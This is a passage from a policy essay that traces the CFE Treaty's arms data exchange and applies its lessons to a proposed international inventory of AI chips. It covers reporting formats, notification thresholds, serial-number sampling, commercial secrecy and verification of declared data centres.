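By 2023, many officials thought the treaty was no longer worth keeping. A senior European official told Rosa Hernández that it did not fit the geopolitical situation and that its limits constrained NATO members while Europe was rearming. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023), which argues for keeping the treaty, quotes Russia's Ryabkov as saying it had "long ceased to correspond to reality".

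These complaints were mostly about the ceilings. Graef told Rosa Hernández that the ceilings were still far above what members held, though Poland might become an exception. Ceilings that high would constrain hardly anyone, but the returns could still be useful, because a government can learn a good deal from a list of its neighbour's brigades even when the neighbour is far below its limit.

The case against the exchange was that the data had become more sensitive for the states that supplied them, while Russia supplied nothing in return. NATO members' returns gave the coordinates of every barracks with reportable equipment, and in wartime a government had good reason to keep such a list from Russia. That is a better argument for suspension than the treaty's age, and it applies to any exchange in which one recipient cannot be trusted to keep the data from an outsider.

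### Proposals for a new exchange

Recent proposals mostly start from a ceasefire in Ukraine. Simonet, a former adviser to the French mission to the OSCE who worked on the treaty from 2008 to 2012, suggests a "mini-CFE" for Russia and Ukraine in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025). The two sides would limit or withdraw heavy weapons in agreed areas, exchange data and accept inspections. He would also add drones to the treaty's categories and require reports on weapons diverted to unauthorised users.

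His precedent is an agreement in the Balkans that followed the 1995 Dayton peace accords. It set ceilings for the same five categories of weapon as the CFE Treaty and led to the destruction of 6,580 weapons. Its information exchange and inspections were also modelled on the treaty. Its members were still holding review conferences in November 2024, so small groups of former enemies can evidently keep such a system going after a war.

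Ukraine would be a harder case. Zagorski (2024) reports broad agreement that reviving arms control will take a long time, and assumes that the war will end in a ceasefire with both sides still claiming the same territory. The location column in the CFE format would then be a problem, because it names the host country of forces abroad. Russia would presumably list a brigade in Donetsk as being on its own soil, and Ukraine could not accept that data return without appearing to concede the territory. Negotiators could avoid this by using only coordinates and stating that these imply nothing about sovereignty.

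Others want a wider framework. Graef (2025) proposes that the OSCE prepare a common agenda on arms control and military transparency for 2025 and 2026, support ceasefire monitoring and review the rules on announcing exercises. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture After the Russo-Ukraine War* argues for a new agreement covering the whole continent.

Governments have so far moved the other way, with Kazakhstan's suspension in December 2025 and Ukraine's decree nine months later. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, ruled out discussions with the West on conventional weapons until they dealt with the root causes of the security crisis, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

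## What could an international inventory of AI chips take from this system?

A compute inventory is a declared list of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, with their locations and holders. Researchers published several proposals for one in 2025, mostly to check compliance with limits on AI development. By December 2026 no governments had publicly agreed to exchange such a list. If they do, they could draw on 33 years of experience with a similar exchange among many states under the CFE Treaty.

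### What researchers have proposed

Developers need thousands of chips to train an advanced AI model, and the chips are expensive and come from a small number of factories. Outsiders can therefore count chips more easily than they can follow software or research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that relies on this and would ban training above a set amount of computation. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

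Under the draft, each government would have to list every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" based on their operations per second. For each cluster, the government would report the location, the types and numbers of chips, the connections between them and their serial numbers where available. It would submit the first register to a new technical body within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce every planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead, even within its own borders, and wait for approval.

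Two papers from June 2025 outline ways to collect the data from companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners would tell a regulator which chips they hold and where, and update the entry with every sale. A second registry would cover data centres that use more than about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. It might include data centres that have no AI chips but could be converted. The paper estimates that both registries could be ready in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chip makers and their suppliers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with customs, shipping and purchase records.

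### What governments have agreed

Some governments already collect data of this kind for their own use. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing license applications case by case for exports to China of chips below certain performance limits, according to the Federal Register (2026). Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that applicants must tell the American government how many units they have shipped in the United States, give the chips' specifications and list certain remote users. The United States does not have to share this information with any other state.

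In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its main product so far is a plan for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the proposed talks (Khaama Press, *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

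Presidents Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but did not put this in a written statement. This oral understanding is much less than an agreement to exchange tables of holdings every year.

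Other groups of states have not agreed to an inventory either. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Another group of twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed that call, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article that favours monitoring compute for the most capable systems.

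### How the proposals use the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty gets little attention in the literature on verifying AI agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and mention the treaty only briefly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on nuclear agreements. Scher and colleagues cite the warship inventories of the 1922 Washington naval treaty, the exchange of coordinates under the START I nuclear treaty, and inspections of chemical weapons plants and nuclear facilities as precedents for their chip register.

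The CFE Treaty is a closer match in some ways. Its members had to keep track of tens of thousands of movable items that were in daily use and spread over thousands of sites in about thirty countries. The comparison below is inferred from the treaty's rules and record, and none of these researchers has proposed it.

### A specimen return for one data centre

Suppose Corvane, an invented cloud company based in State B, runs a data centre at Lenfeld in State A. The site has 200,000 chips in service, of which 150,000 are type A, each equal to one H100, and 50,000 are type B, each equal to 2.5 H100s. The table shows how State A might report the site in its return.

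| Field | Entry for Lenfeld | CFE counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Site number | D0031, permanent | Record number of a declared site |
| Location | Coordinates to 10 seconds of arc | Location column of Charts III and V |
| Host state | State A | Host country, for forces stationed abroad |
| Holder | Corvane, based in State B | Unit, and the state it belonged to |
| Chips in service | 150,000 type A; 50,000 type B | Holdings by type in Chart III |
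| Computing capacity in service | 275,000 H100-equivalents | None, since a tank counted as one tank regardless of quality |
| Chips in storage | 6,000 type B, not yet installed | Equipment in fenced storage sites |
| Chips awaiting export | 2,000 type A, sold to a buyer in State C | Export stock in Chart IV |
| Chips awaiting disposal | 1,500 type A, defective | Decommissioned equipment in Chart IV |
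| Other servers | 12,000, without AI chips | Look-alikes |
| Nearest point of entry | Airport 3 | Chart VI |

Under the CFE Treaty, each state reported its own forces abroad. For chips, it makes more sense for the host state to report, because it can require the company to answer questions and can let inspectors into the building. Scher and colleagues also make each government responsible for the clusters in its own jurisdiction. State B could still list the chips that its companies hold abroad. Other members could then compare the two entries for Lenfeld, much as CFE states could have compared the matching notices that Russia promised in 1996 for equipment from beyond the Urals.

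The three lines for chips that are out of service follow from the treaty's experience with exemptions. Belarus, for example, swapped tanks it had listed as awaiting export for tanks in its active units. A company could do the same with chips much faster, by moving them from a storeroom to a server hall. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep counting defective and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, left decommissioned weapons out of the count up to a cap.

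The CFE returns did not identify individual weapons. A chip inventory could improve on them by listing serial numbers, so that other members could follow each chip from the factory to Lenfeld and on to State C.

Serial numbers would also spare inspectors from counting 200,000 chips. They could draw 100 numbers at random from the return and ask to see those chips. If 3 per cent of the declared chips (6,000) had gone elsewhere, the chance of noticing would be

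1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

To find undeclared chips, the inspectors would have to choose racks at random and check whether the chips in them were on the list.

### The 10 per cent rule applied to chips

Under the CFE Treaty's 10 per cent rule, Corvane could add 19,999 chips at Lenfeld between exchanges without triggering a notification. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 chips.

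A few unreported tanks per brigade posed little military risk, but a few thousand chips can do a great deal of computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft would allow for training a new model. At the same efficiency, 19,999 H100s would need about 14 hours.

The rule would also work differently at a site that is growing quickly. An army brigade might keep the same number of tanks for years. If Lenfeld grew steadily at a rate of 2.5-fold a year, the time t in days until it crossed the threshold would follow from

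2.5^(t/365) = 1.1, so t = 365 × ln 1.1 / ln 2.5 ≈ 38

If the figures were as of 1 January, as in the CFE Treaty, the site would cross the threshold around 8 February every year. By the end of the five-day reporting period, it would have about 2,800 more chips than the notification listed.

An inventory would need a clear rule on whether a site must notify again after its first notification. If each site had to send only one notification between exchanges, Lenfeld would end the year with 500,000 chips while the other members' records showed 220,000. If the threshold were reset after each notification, Lenfeld would send nine in the year, and its holdings would never differ from its last reported figure by more than 10 per cent for longer than the reporting period.

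Negotiators could instead set a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents. They could also combine the two, with a threshold of 10 per cent subject to a minimum of 16 and a maximum of 1,000. The table shows how much a site could add without notice under each rule.

| Capacity at the last exchange, in H100-equivalents | 10 per cent rule | Fixed threshold of 1,000 | Combined threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
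| 100 | 9 | 999 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 199 | 999 | 199 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| 200,000 | 19,999 | 999 | 999 |

A fixed threshold would let a small site grow elevenfold without notifying anyone. The combined threshold avoids this and also covers the largest sites, but it creates more paperwork. A site that grew from 200,000 to 500,000 chips in a year would have to send about 300 notifications, almost one a day. A monthly figure would be simpler for such sites. The CFE members made a similar choice in 1996, when they asked Russia for data on the Kushchevskaya depot every three months. A monthly return from Lenfeld would still leave up to 16,000 new chips unreported in the first month, so Scher and colleagues' rule of announcing every shipment in advance would be stricter than any of these thresholds.

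None of the thresholds would work well if it applied only to single sites. A company with 40 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each could add 999 to every site, or 39,960 in all, without having to report it. A 10 per cent rule for the company's total would not help, because the total would grow by just under 10 per cent. CFE divisions had the same problem when each of their brigades received a few tanks. A fixed threshold of 1,000 for the company as a whole would require it to report the increase.

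The thresholds also need to measure computing capacity instead of the number of chips. If Corvane replaced all its type A chips at Lenfeld with type B, it would still have 200,000 chips, but its capacity would rise from 275,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The CFE rule also ignored changes of type, but the treaty's ceilings counted a new tank the same as an old one.

### Private owners and commercial secrets

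Governments in the CFE Treaty declared weapons held by their own armed forces, and they could order commanders to report how many they had. Most AI chips belong to companies, and the chips' owner, the data center's operator and the customer renting the chips may be three different firms in three countries. A government could submit an inaccurate declaration in good faith because a company had misled it.

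Scher and colleagues write that governments could require companies by law to report their clusters, check sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and use the police if they suspect smuggling. The United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way, through a 1998 act of Congress and regulations for companies. The draft would not nationalise chips. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

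Companies would also object to the disclosure itself, because competitors would learn a lot about what a company could train at a site from the number and type of chips there and how they are connected. Baker replies that governments have managed similar concerns before. Nearly all states agreed to declare their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

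The CFE Treaty required less detail about some equipment, such as the troop carriers of internal security forces, which suggests a compromise. An inventory could similarly give the full entry for Lenfeld to a technical body and inspectors, and give the other members only State A's total. Leaks would be less likely, but most governments could no longer check the figures themselves.

Concerns about secrecy could make states less willing to share data in a crisis. NATO members stopped sending data to Belarus partly because they expected it to reach Russia. A list of the largest data centres would be just as useful to an enemy choosing targets, although many of these sites are already publicly known and visible from the air.

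### Chips that someone else uses from abroad

A tank threatens the area around it, so neighbours learned most of what they wanted to know from the locations listed in a CFE return. The location of AI chips would reveal less, because a company in one country can rent chips in another and train a model on them remotely. If State A reported 200,000 chips at Lenfeld, its return would not show that a firm in State D was using half of them.

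The US government has been trying to close this gap in its own export controls. According to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, companies may need licences to send chips to foreign data centres that could serve customers from China and other restricted countries. The rule would apply above a computing capacity equal to about 750 H100s, and exporters and operators would have to check who owns their customers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

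An inventory could add a column for large customers and their home states. These entries would be hard to verify, because customers can change within hours and rent through intermediaries. Counting the chips also would not show what they were doing, just as a CFE return did not show whether a brigade was ready to fight.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat counting as only part of the task. They want governments to check that declared uses are accurate, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has hidden ones. Their options include security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that check whether a site's power use matches its declared work. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could start sooner, but the researchers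 are unsure how well they would work.

### Fast replacement

The CFE negotiators defined a battle tank by its weight and gun, and the definition lasted for the life of the treaty. Chip definitions would become outdated much faster. The American rule of January 2026 sets limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth, and a manufacturer could design a chip just below them. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents might also become too high if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation.

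Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the size of the clusters that states must declare. If waiting would be dangerous, the change would take effect immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to it. Under the CFE Treaty, any member could block a change to the forms, and Russia's dispute with the United States over look-alikes shows how long a disagreement over one type of vehicle could last.

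### Chips outside the agreement

A company or government could ship chips to a non-member during negotiations on an inventory, much as the Soviet Union moved weapons beyond the Urals before signing the CFE Treaty. Chips are also much easier to move than tanks. Scher and colleagues want worldwide membership for this reason, and expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

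If the largest producers took part, other members could estimate how many chips were missing from the returns, even without access to every country. Let P be the number of chips made since the inventory began, D the number with a certificate of destruction, R the number in all the returns and X the number sold to non-members. The number unaccounted for is

U = P − D − R − X

If factories had made 5,000,000 chips, and members had destroyed 200,000, declared 4,500,000 and sold 250,000 to outsiders, 50,000 would be unaccounted for. Some of these would be in clusters too small to declare, so the gap would justify questions but would not prove a violation. The CFE members could not make this calculation because the treaty exempted weapons still in the factory. For chips, the production registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would supply the number made. It would not show who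 held the chips made before the inventory began, so the first declaration would matter as much as it did in 1990.

Finding undeclared sites would still depend on intelligence and inspections. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities at first and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably.

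The draft treaty includes challenge inspections for suspected sites. Under Article III, the council of the United States and China approves these inspections and makes its decisions by consensus. Read on its own, Article III would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. A CFE member could also refuse a challenge inspection, but other members could request one without its consent.

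The number of inspections looks manageable, at least for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of data centres above 1 megawatt. If there were 5,000, inspecting 15 per cent of them a year, the CFE Treaty's long-term rate, would take 750 inspections a year. The same rate would mean about 510 a year for the objects that the treaty's members declared in 1991. Covering every cluster above 16 H100s would take many more inspections unless owners first moved their chips into fewer buildings.

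### What more members would add

Most current thinking on AI agreements focuses on the United States and China. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), for example, reviews methods that either government could use alone or that both could agree on. Two countries can negotiate faster than thirty, and each has to trust only the other with its data.

A two-party exchange would leave out chips that American or Chinese companies rent in the Gulf or South-East Asia, unless the two governments declared them on behalf of hosts who had not agreed to inspections. If the host states were members, each foreign-held chip would appear in two returns, and the host and the company's home government would both have to falsify their returns in the same way to avoid a mismatch. Russia and Armenia did both leave the same tanks out of their returns, but this is harder to arrange between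 rivals.

More members would also mean more inspection reports to share, as NATO and its Eastern partners shared theirs through the VERITY database. An exchange among many states can outlast the departure of one. Russia stopped exchanging returns in December 2007, which would have ended a two-party exchange, but the other CFE members continued for almost sixteen years.

Each additional member of a chip inventory would be another possible source of leaks. A CFE member could not control what happened to its annual data once 29 others had a copy. If states reported to one technical body instead, each would send its data only once, but all of them would have to trust that body's staff.

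The ten signatories of the November declaration could try out an exchange among themselves. They include chip producers, such as South Korea and Japan, and hosts of large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting with a small group and a simple form. The group could learn whether companies report accurately and whether the thresholds are practical. It would learn nothing about China's chips, and without Taiwan it would lack production figures for most of the world's supply.
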